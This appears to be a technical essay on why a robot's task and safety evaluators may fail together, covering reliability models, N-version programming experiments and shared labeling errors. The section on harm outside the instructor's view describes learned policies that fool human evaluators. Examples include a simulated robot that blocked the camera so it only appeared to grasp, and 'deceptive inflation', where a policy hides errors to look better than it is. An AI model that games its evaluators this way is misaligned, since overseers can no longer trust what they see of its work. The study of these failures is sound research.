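Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same process. That assumption fits two copies of a safety evaluator better than a safety evaluator paired with a task evaluator, because the latter two learn from different labels and may receive different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so an input that is hard for programs developed by one method may be easy for those developed by the other.

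If $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are the two difficulties, and the evaluators still fail independently within each situation, both miss in situation $x$ with probability $\theta_A(x)\theta_B(x)$. Averaging across situations gives

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_Ap_B+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A covariance replaces the variance. It is negative when the situations that are hard for one evaluator tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

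Suppose the safety evaluator now has an overhead camera. The jug never blocks its view, but glare from a window does in a different 10% of harmful runs. Each evaluator misses 41% of the harmful runs in its own weak scenes and 1% of the others.

| Scene | Share of harmful runs | Task evaluator misses | Safety evaluator misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
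| Jug blocks the table camera | 10% | 41% | 1% | 0.41% |
| Glare spoils the overhead picture | 10% | 1% | 41% | 0.41% |
| All scenes | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.09% |

Each evaluator still misses 5% of harmful runs on average, but the share that both miss has fallen from 1.69% to 0.09%. In 10,000 harmful runs, both now miss 9 instead of 169. If their errors were independent, both would miss 25.

Evaluators with different weaknesses fail together less often than independent evaluators would only if their weak scenes coincide less often than chance would produce. In the table, glare and a blocked view never occur together. If each affected 10% of runs regardless of the other, they would coincide in 1% of runs, and the joint rate would be exactly 0.25%, the same as under independence. A designer would need a reason to expect a lower rate. For example, glare might come only in the evening, when nobody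 puts out the jugs that block the view.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that negative correlation may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, and they see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied the model to Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs. Data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, gave a negative correlation, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

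The model still gives a reason to mix methods even when the covariance is positive. Suppose two evaluators built by method A would have the same joint miss rate as two built by method B. Since the average of $(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2$ cannot be negative,

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B]\le\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_A^2]+\mathbb{E}[\theta_B^2]\big).$$

The left side is the joint rate of a mixed pair, and the right side is the joint rate shared by the two matched pairs. The mixed pair therefore does at least as well on average, and strictly better if the methods' difficulties differ in situations that actually arise. Littlewood states the same result for hardware components of two designs.

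A designer cannot choose between two safety evaluators by their individual miss rates alone. Suppose the original task evaluator, which is weak only when the view is blocked, is paired with a crude safety evaluator that misses 30% of harm in every scene. The covariance is zero because the crude evaluator's miss rate is the same in every scene, so the joint miss rate is $0.05\times0.30$, or 1.5%. That is slightly lower than the joint rate with the safety evaluator that misses only 5% of harm but is weak in the same scenes as the task evaluator. If the crude evaluator missed 40%, the joint rate would be 2%, and the more accurate safety evaluator would be the better choice despite the overlap.

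### The beta-factor shortcut

Safety engineers often need an estimate before anyone has worked out which situations are difficult. They usually use Fleming's beta-factor model, which splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those in which a common cause disables the whole group. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default in standards such as the international functional safety standard IEC 61508.

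For two evaluators with the same miss rate $p$, the joint rate is approximately

$$P(\text{both miss})\approx\beta p+(1-\beta)^2p^2.$$

The first term covers misses from the common cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* puts $\beta$ at about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share their environment, design or maintenance. With $p=5\%$, that range gives a joint miss rate between 0.30% and 0.70%. The joint miss rate of 1.69% in the blocked-view example corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 31%.

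Learned evaluators may share failures more often than ordinary equipment does. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the model to AI reviewers, using a reported finding that nine language-model judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. Assuming a miss rate of 10%, they calculate a $\beta$ of about 0.46, compared with the roughly 0.005 to 0.05 expected under IEC 61508 for diverse programmable electronics. At our 5% miss rate, 0.46 would mean a joint rate of about 2.4%. They call the comparison indicative only, partly because the judges scored generated text rather than carrying out audits. It also provides little direct evidence about a pair of task and safety evaluators, which answer different questions.

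Using a single number assumes that common-cause failures remain a fixed share of the total as components improve, which Littlewood questions. Suppose $\beta$ is 30%, so common causes account for 1.5 of the 5 percentage points. If better training halves every kind of miss, the common part falls to 0.75 points and $\beta$ stays at 30%. But if training halves the total by removing only misses peculiar to one evaluator, the common part stays at 1.5 points and $\beta$ doubles to 60%. The second case seems plausible when engineers add training data for each evaluator but do not move the blocked camera. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which pattern is typical.

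Even with a fixed $\beta$, the effect on design can be large. Littlewood cites an earlier calculation for a system that works as long as two of its three components do. To keep the system's failure probability below 1 in 1,000, each component could fail up to 18 times in 1,000 if failures were independent. With realistic common causes, that limit drops to about 5 in 1,000. Estimates of $\beta$ from the available data range from 0.07 to 0.4.

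The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause defeats every component with certainty, which matters to a designer considering a third evaluator. In the blocked scenes of the earlier example, each evaluator still has a 59% chance of catching the harm, so a third one of the same kind would cut the joint miss rate from 1.69% to about 0.7%. A beta-factor model fitted to the same two-evaluator figures predicts about 1.6%, because it assumes the third evaluator would also miss every common-cause case. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a correlation between pairs sets only an upper limit on the share of faults that every reviewer would miss. For two evaluators, an engineer can use either model because they agree by construction.

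### Correlated false alarms stop the robot less often

Overlapping errors have one benefit. Suppose the designers run both evaluators while the robot works and let either one stop it. A harmful run gets through only if both miss, but a harmless run is interrupted if either raises a false alarm. If the false alarm rates on harmless runs are $f_A$ and $f_B$,

$$P(\text{needless stop})=f_A+f_B-P(\text{both raise a false alarm}).$$

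The more often false alarms coincide, the fewer runs they interrupt. If each evaluator raises 500 false alarms over 10,000 harmless runs and the alarms are independent, both evaluators flag 25 of the runs and the robot stops needlessly on 975. With a correlation of 0.3, both flag about 168 runs, and needless stops fall to about 832. The evaluators still raise 1,000 false alarms between them, but more of these fall on runs that the other evaluator would have stopped anyway.

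Li uses nearly identical figures to show that the same dependence between errors can help or harm. In the intrusion-detection system, an error at either stage spoils the result, so it helps if errors fall on the same inputs. In a redundant system, which fails only if every component does, the same overlap is harmful. The effects would also reverse at our table if the robot stopped only when both evaluators objected. Correlated false alarms would then cause more needless stops, while correlated misses would let fewer harmful runs through.

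Misses and false alarms occur in different runs, so their correlations can differ. A jug that hides a spill from both evaluators makes their misses more correlated, while a reflection that both mistake for broken glass makes their false alarms more correlated. If either evaluator can stop a run, a designer would ideally remove the jug's effect but could tolerate the reflection's, because a hazard goes undetected only when both evaluators miss it.

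If the evaluators' errors had a correlation of 0.3 on both harmful and harmless runs, and all the error rates were 5%, the share of harmful runs missed by both would be 1.4 percentage points higher than if the errors were independent, and the share of harmless runs stopped needlessly would be 1.4 points lower. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a million runs would include about 14 more harmful runs that neither evaluator stopped and about 14,200 fewer needless stops.

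## Do separately built safeguards fail independently in engineering?

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that safeguards built separately will still tend to fail together, but they had no data on real difficulty. Software engineers have since measured how often joint failures happen, mostly in experiments on N-version programming, the design that Eckhardt and Lee modelled. In this design, a majority vote among separately written versions of a program decides the output. Because the versions answer the same question, researchers with a trusted reference program can count joint failures exactly. This is much harder for a task evaluator and a safety evaluator, which answer different questions.

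### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email, to avoid giving hints in conversation.

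Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for every version might have removed mistakes they shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of the reference program. A version failed on an input if any of these values was wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

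To find out how many joint failures chance would produce, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of version $i$. If the versions fail independently, the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails are

$$P_0=\prod_i(1-p_i),\qquad P_1=\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j).$$

Two or more then fail with probability $P_{\text{more}}=1-P_0-P_1$. Over a million inputs that comes to about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog analysis of the published counts. The test statistic measures the gap between the observed count $K$ and the prediction in standard deviations:

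$$z=\frac{K-nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}=100.51.$$

A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The total does not show how much the pairs differed. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of them. If the two had been independent, they would probably have had no joint failures. Version 20 would therefore have been useless as a backup for version 8. By contrast, versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected under independence. The programmers in both pairs worked thousands of miles apart, so an engineer could not have known from separation alone which kind of pair to expect.

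### Shared mistakes and shared hard cases

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times because of this. Another failed 37 times, and the first version also failed each of those times.

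But a shared mistake doesn't always cause many joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the faults and found that versions with apparently different errors could also fail on the same inputs. They concluded that some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. Checking the versions only for identical mistakes would have missed these errors.

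*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes one way this can happen. Suppose a program outputs "true" if any of several checks is true. A mistake in one check then affects the output only when all the other checks are false, which depends on the input and so happens for every version at once. Suppose the other checks are all false on 10% of inputs, and one check in each version gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, independently of the other version. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs, and both fail on $0.1\times0.01^2$, or 0.001%. That is ten times the product of their failure rates, even though the underlying errors are independent.

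Bishop notes that the anti-missile specification contains many such "or" steps and may be close to a worst case. An evaluator has a similar structure if it lowers a run's score as soon as any frame looks wrong. It has many chances to detect a spill that stays in view for five seconds, but if the spill is visible in only one frame, both evaluators can detect it only in that frame.

### The critics and the reply

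Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no strict development process, that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also thought the program was too small to allow much diversity. In their own flight-control project, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

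The critic Mark Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. A voting system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong answers match, so he thought it was a mistake to count every case in which most versions failed.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, and so had not tested independence. They replied to Joseph that a system without a usable answer has also failed. As for quality, their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 0.6% in a later NASA experiment with 20 programs. The NASA researchers, who included one of the critics and used a method closely related to the one the critics recommended, also rejected independence.

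The two sides also disagreed about specifications. Knight and Leveson's was short because it described what the program should do but not how. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms. Such detail leaves less room for misunderstanding, but it also makes the programs more alike, and everyone who follows the specification will repeat any mistake in it.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence. A stricter process may well leave fewer faults, but that is no reason to expect the remaining ones to cause failures independently. They also acknowledged that their result applied to one small program and that all the university experiments, including theirs, had limitations such as the use of students.

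### How much the extra versions still helped

Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions are useless. In their reply, they report that the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average majority vote of three on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. The versions' failure counts imply that, if failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.0001% of inputs, more than 600 times less often than the average version. Voting still had a substantial benefit, though much less than independence would have given.

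Bishop reports a smaller gain in the NASA experiment, where the average group of three failed about 4 times less often than a single version. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the groups masked every failure, but some of the others reduced failures by 20% or less. In a later flight-control experiment that followed the critics' stricter process, the average group of three did about 13 times better than a single version. Bishop attributes this largely to better programs with fewer common faults. The stricter process therefore helped, as the critics had argued, but it did not make the failures independent.

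These figures are for majority votes. If either of two evaluators can stop the robot, the arrangement is more like the paired programs in some transport systems. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. Both programs should produce the same output, so any disagreement is a warning. The same rule would not suit a task evaluator and a safety evaluator, because they can disagree and both be right.

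### Ariane 5 and the limits of identical copies

Many redundant systems run identical copies of one design instead of separately written versions. Copies protect against a broken part, because two parts seldom wear out at the same moment, but not against a design mistake that the same input triggers in every copy.

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was a standby backup for the other. Their software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 moved horizontally much faster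 early in its flight than Ariane 4 did, so the number was too large and the conversion failed.

The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. According to the board, both units were still healthy when they shut down. The board blamed a culture of preparing only for random hardware failures.

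Software from a second team might have saved the Ariane 5 rocket. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail and had protected four of them, so another team might well have protected the one that failed. But the second team would have worked from the same specification, which contained the shutdown rule and, by agreement among the project partners, left out Ariane 5's trajectory. Using a second team would therefore have improved the odds without removing the shared cause.

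Running a copy of the safety evaluator on a second computer would repeat the Ariane arrangement, because both copies would miss the same spill. A separately trained task evaluator differs more from the safety evaluator than a copy would, but it can still miss the same things if the instructions behind both sets of labels left them out.

### Programs written by language models

N-version programming was rare for decades because writing a program several times was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and in 2026 three research groups tested whether those versions fail together.

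In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

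The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can enclose the points when they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different agents. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

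Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a group could easily outvote it. Without that program, the average would have been about 173 failures for a single program and at least 112 for a group of three, a much smaller improvement.

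Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification. It did not define how to measure certain angles, and two readings that agree in exact arithmetic gave different answers at limited precision. Knight and Leveson had revised the specification carefully and believed that none of the common faults in their experiment came from it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 contest-style problems. A majority vote of three programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, and a vote of five raised it to 91%. Both gains were less than half of what independent failures would have allowed. Votes of three achieved 27% of the possible gain when every program came from the same model and 44% when the programs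 came from different models. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt made little difference.

The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same weakness. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure, most of which came from one mistaken approach.

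No combination of models beat the best single model, because weaker models can outvote a stronger one. This limitation doesn't apply when two evaluators can each reject a run. A weak second evaluator may add false alarms, but it can't make the first one miss more bad runs.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) studied an arrangement closer to that one, in which a pair fails only if both programs fail. It compared programs written by 14 language models with contest entries that people wrote before such models were widely used. The table shows how many times more often a single program failed than a pair, for two of the three problems studied.

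| Problem | Single program's failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest number sequence (3n+1) | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Divisibility of factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both problems, as expected from Littlewood and Miller's model when the two sources find different inputs hard. On roughly three quarters of the first problem's test inputs, people failed about 43% of the time and commercial models about 2.5%. Some groups of mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, but on the second problem the mixed pairs were still far from independent. Almeida and colleagues warn that ratios at very low failure rates can depend on a single remaining fault, so the exact figures are less reliable than the ranking.

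On the third problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, the models failed on most inputs where people usually succeeded. Almeida and colleagues suspect the models did not follow requirements such as the exact output format. If so, many programs failed because they mishandled one instruction in the same way, even when their method was sound.

### From specifications to labelling instructions

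In one experiment that Bishop reviews, on programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only 2 of the 12 from the specification. Tests are unlikely to reveal an omission in a specification if the people who write them rely on the same document. For learned evaluators, the closest equivalent of a shared specification is a shared set of labelling instructions.

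Suppose the instructions for our dish-clearing robot say nothing about spilled water. Annotators may ignore a puddle both when they rate the task and when they label the danger. If the test labels follow the same instructions, both evaluators will appear correct when they approve the run. Better training or more careful annotators won't fix this, because the annotators are already following the instructions correctly.

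When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Two evaluators that receive the same images could also find the same inputs hard, such as a jug in front of the camera or a contact that lasts a fraction of a second.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to the evaluators. The programs all computed the same outputs, whereas the two evaluators judge different things and may therefore rely on different features of a scene, which could make their errors overlap less. But every program received the complete input, while a robot's evaluators may share an incomplete view and a base model, which could make their errors overlap more.

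Two evaluators' joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of their separate miss rates. If both miss 5% of harmful runs, they can fail together at most 20 times as often as independence predicts. Versions 8 and 20 failed together about 1,000 times as often as independence predicts, which was possible only because each failed so rarely.

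## Do an instructor's mistakes enter both evaluators?

An instructor can make mistakes even when the labelling instructions are complete. Suppose the robot arm lowers a plate into the tub and traps the diner's fingers against the rim. The plate rests on the fingers instead of in the tub, so the run has failed at the task and hurt someone. But the arm blocks the camera, and in the recording the plate appears to be in place. The instructor gives the run a 5 and labels it safe.

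Suppose the arm hides the rim in 40 recorded runs and pinched the diner in 20 of them. Neither evaluator can tell from the picture which runs had a pinch, but correct labels would still teach both to mark down every run with this view. If a run with a pinch earns a task mark of 1 and the others earn 5, the average mark would be 3 and the estimated danger 50%. With the instructor's labels, the average is 5 and the estimated danger is zero. Both evaluators therefore learn to approve runs in which the arm hides the rim, and both wrongly approve the same runs, those in which the arm pinches the diner.

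### Why more labels remove some mistakes but not others

Some mistakes are random slips. If instructors each mislabel 10% of runs through independent lapses of attention, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a vote of five 0.9%. An evaluator does some of this averaging itself, because it learns from many similar runs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how well reward models for chatbots withstand random labels. With 25% random noise, the model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, and with 50% it still scored 0.757. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

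A slip can still make both labels on a run wrong, for example if the instructor looks away during a visible pinch and then fills in both. But the instructor won't look away at every pinch, so correct labels on similar runs outweigh the mistake.

A systematic error recurs under the same circumstances. Everyone who watches the blocked recording sees the same tidy tub, so 400 more runs from that camera would add more of the same false labels. Simulated instructors don't always err this way. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) tested robot learning with one simulated teacher that errs mostly on close comparisons and another that flips 10% or 15% of its answers at random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models teachers whose errors depend on features of the run, which is closer to an instructor who errs whenever the arm blocks the view.

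For a pair of evaluators, a systematic error acts like the common cause in the beta-factor model. Suppose the instructor overlooks 3% of harmful runs in both sets of labels, and both evaluators learn to approve those runs. Each evaluator also misses 2% of the remaining harmful runs, independently of the other. Each then misses 4.94% in total, and the joint miss rate is

$$0.03+0.97(0.02)^2\approx0.0304.$$

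The joint miss rate is about 12 times the 0.24% expected if all the evaluators' errors were independent. In a test that used the same instructor's labels, the measured joint miss rate would be only 0.04%.

### Harm outside the instructor's view

The best-known case of a misleading view comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on non-experts' choices between short clips of behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Collecting more labels from the original view would not have helped them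 do this.

That experiment had a task evaluator but no safety evaluator. If someone had used the same clips to judge whether the robot was holding a knife securely, the false grasp would probably have misled them about safety too. OpenAI describes a single case and gives no figure for how often people were fooled.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an evaluator learns from a person who sees only part of what happens. Let $s$ be everything that happens in a run, $o(s)$ what the person sees of it, and $G(s)$ the run's true worth. The person can't observe $s$ directly, so they form a belief $B(s'\mid o)$ about how likely each possible course of events $s'$ is, given the view. They then compare runs by their expected worth under that belief. If the same events always produce the same view, an evaluator trained on unlimited comparisons learns

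$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s'),$$

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

At our table, suppose a clean placement is worth 1 and one that pinches the diner is worth −9. When the arm blocks the view, the instructor believes that 2% of placements pinch the diner, so they value each blocked placement at $0.98(1)+0.02(-9)=0.80$ and rank it above a slower placement in full view, worth 0.70. If half the blocked placements actually pinch the diner, their true average value is −4. To rank the two correctly, the instructor would have to believe that more than 3% of blocked placements pinch the diner.

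Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of error has predictable effects on the policy. Compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look best to the person, one that looks best but isn't must do at least one of two things. It may lead the person to overestimate its performance more, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real performance so that the person underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. An arm that lowers plates behind its own elbow would show deceptive inflation, and one that wastes time holding each plate up to the camera would show overjustification.

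Knowing about the blind spot doesn't always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues show that different scores can fit the same choices, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the person's beliefs. If every pinch at our table is hidden, we can learn only the weighted average of 0.80 from the choices. Values of 1 for a clean placement and −9 for a pinch produce that average, but so do values of 0.80 for both, which would make the evaluator rate a pinch as highly as a clean placement.

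They tested the theory with a simulated person and a program that installs software and can hide its error messages. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four cases. Training that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The proofs and experiments concern a single score. But the belief that leads the instructor to give a blocked run a high task mark also makes a pinch seem unlikely, so the same error should enter the safety labels.

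A brief event can escape notice even when nothing blocks the camera. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents a model that judges from video whether a robot succeeded, warns that sampling only some frames can miss a contact or a spill. Automatic labels can also miss failures. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) explains that when a robot's own detector wrongly reports success, the failed run enters the training data as a good example.

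### Dangers the instructor doesn't recognise

An instructor may see the whole run and still not recognize a danger in it, and a second camera wouldn't fix that. Suppose the arm sets a hot glass dish in cold water at the bottom of the tub. A cook would mark the run down for both task and safety, because the dish is likely to crack and could cut someone. An instructor who doesn't know this gives the run a 5 and labels it safe.

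*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on expertise. In the study, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and were asked to intervene once per tunnel, when the robot seemed to be in difficulty. Eleven were novices, eleven had intermediate experience and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recorded movements until they intervened.

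The novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They relied on clear signs such as stalling or closeness to an obstacle, whereas more experienced people gave the robot time to recover. If novices depend on visible trouble, they may well overlook a hazard with no obvious sign, such as the hot dish. But the study measured how well people helped the robot explore, and included no such hazards.

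Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, tested what happens when the teacher's judgement is inconsistent. In a car-racing game, a trained network acted as the expert and took over when it rated the car's driving as poor. It often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so some bad situations counted as good. The two methods that learned from its takeovers improved fastest at first but then plateaued. Spencer and colleagues think a human novice might have a similar effect. The network's errors were systematic because a fixed network gives the same situation the same wrong score every time.

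None of these experiments compared experts' and novices' mistakes on task and safety labels for the same runs, so the size of the shared error is unknown.

### A good impression that raises both ratings

An instructor who has a clear view and enough knowledge can still let one judgement influence another. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for cases where an overall impression, or one striking quality, affects the ratings of other qualities. Suppose the arm clears the table with quick, graceful movements but drops a fork into the diner's lap. An impressed instructor may give the run a 5 and dismiss the fork as harmless.

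Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, measured how ratings change when people rate several criteria together. Crowdworkers scored 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, each task asked about a single criterion, and the tasks for different criteria appeared on different days. In the other, workers rated all five criteria at once. Each text received 74 to 100 ratings per criterion in each condition.

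The average ratings hardly changed, but a worker's scores on different criteria for the same text were more alike when given together. The average variance across criteria fell by 37% for reviews (from 0.538 to 0.338) and by 28% for profiles (from 0.558 to 0.404). A halo effect would produce this, but its exact size is uncertain because a worker's standards may drift from day to day, which would also make the separate ratings vary more. The texts had no known true scores, so the experiment can't show how many ratings the halo made wrong. Coherence and readability are also easier to confuse than whether a table was cleared and whether a diner was unhurt.

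Other measurements vary widely. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly trained raters' scores for different qualities of an essay stayed correlated after a statistical model accounted for the essay's real quality. The correlation was 0.07 or less on one set of essays and reached 0.26 elsewhere. When the model also included AI judges, the figures for the same people rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. The paper concludes that halo figures from studies with different methods aren't comparable. A designer therefore can't use a number from essay marking to estimate joint misses by robot evaluators.

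Separate questions might make the instructor notice more. If asked only whether anything could have hurt the diner, the instructor may replay the recording and watch the diner instead of the dishes. The instructor could plausibly notice the dropped fork this way, since it is in plain view. Dai and colleagues' annotators also agreed with each other more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, but they could have agreed on the same mistake.

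Breaking a judgement into parts doesn't always improve it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to assess outputs whose quality the researchers had varied. People identified the intended differences better and faster by choosing between two outputs than by scoring them against rubrics written by experts. The better outputs also tended to be longer, which may have made the choice easier, and the rubrics didn't test a separate question about danger. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) adds that ratings of specific errors may be biased, for example if a confident tone makes a false statement seem true.

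The reply therefore partly answers the concern about inattention and halo effects, although none of these studies tested it on robots. It does little to address the two earlier problems. An instructor who is asked about safety still can't see fingers hidden behind the arm, and one who knows nothing about hot glass will still call it safe to put the dish in water, even after watching it a second time.

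### Silence taken for approval

When an operator supervises a robot live, a decision not to intervene can also become a label. *MILE* (2025) notes that two earlier methods, IWR and Sirius, train directly on the robot's own actions whenever nobody intervenes. Spencer and colleagues make the underlying assumption explicit by counting behaviour as good enough until shortly before a takeover and as bad from then on. In their driving experiments, the last 15 steps, or about 3 metres, counted as bad.

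If the operator can't see the pinched fingers, nobody takes over and the arm finishes its task. Engineers who treat the lack of intervention as approval then have a run that looks both successful and safe, and they can train both evaluators on it even though nobody asked the operator to judge the run.

Slow reactions can have the same effect. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) recorded how people responded to robot errors outside the laboratory. They reacted to 97.67% of the errors, after 18.81 seconds on average. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average. The reactions also included speech as well as physical help. Still, if our operator stops the arm 19 seconds after a pinch and the training method counts only the last 5 seconds before the stop as bad, the pinch and the 14 seconds after it become examples of good behaviour.

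An instructor's silence may also mean only that the robot is making progress. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people took over, but they tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed. On held-out data, a rule based on recent progress caught 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. Only 17.5% of the progress rule's predictions were correct, so stalling is far from a full explanation of when people intervene.

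These participants were told to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to danger. It does show a risk in reusing such records to train a safety evaluator. An arm that pinches the diner while clearing quickly is still making good progress, so an operator with those instructions has no reason to step in. A safety evaluator that learns from the lack of intervention would then be learning about progress, which the task evaluator is meant to judge.

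Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested the harm from treating silence as approval when people react late. Human experts supervised a simulated car in three traffic settings, and they sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover. The experts graded the delay behind each takeover on a four-level scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that they could not prevent. The method then learns to rank driving that led to a late takeover below driving that an equally or more alert expert left alone, so silence from an inattentive expert counts for less.

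The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. All the methods also learned from experts' driving. HG-DAgger is an older method that copies the expert's actions and ignores the periods without a takeover.

| Method | Use of driving without a takeover | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues | Good, except shortly before a takeover | 100% | 29.9% | 43.8% |
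| HG-DAgger | Ignored | 85% | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| Human comparisons | People compare pairs of clips | 83% | 31.9% | 45.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Depends on how alert the expert was | 34% | 23.6% | 39.9% |

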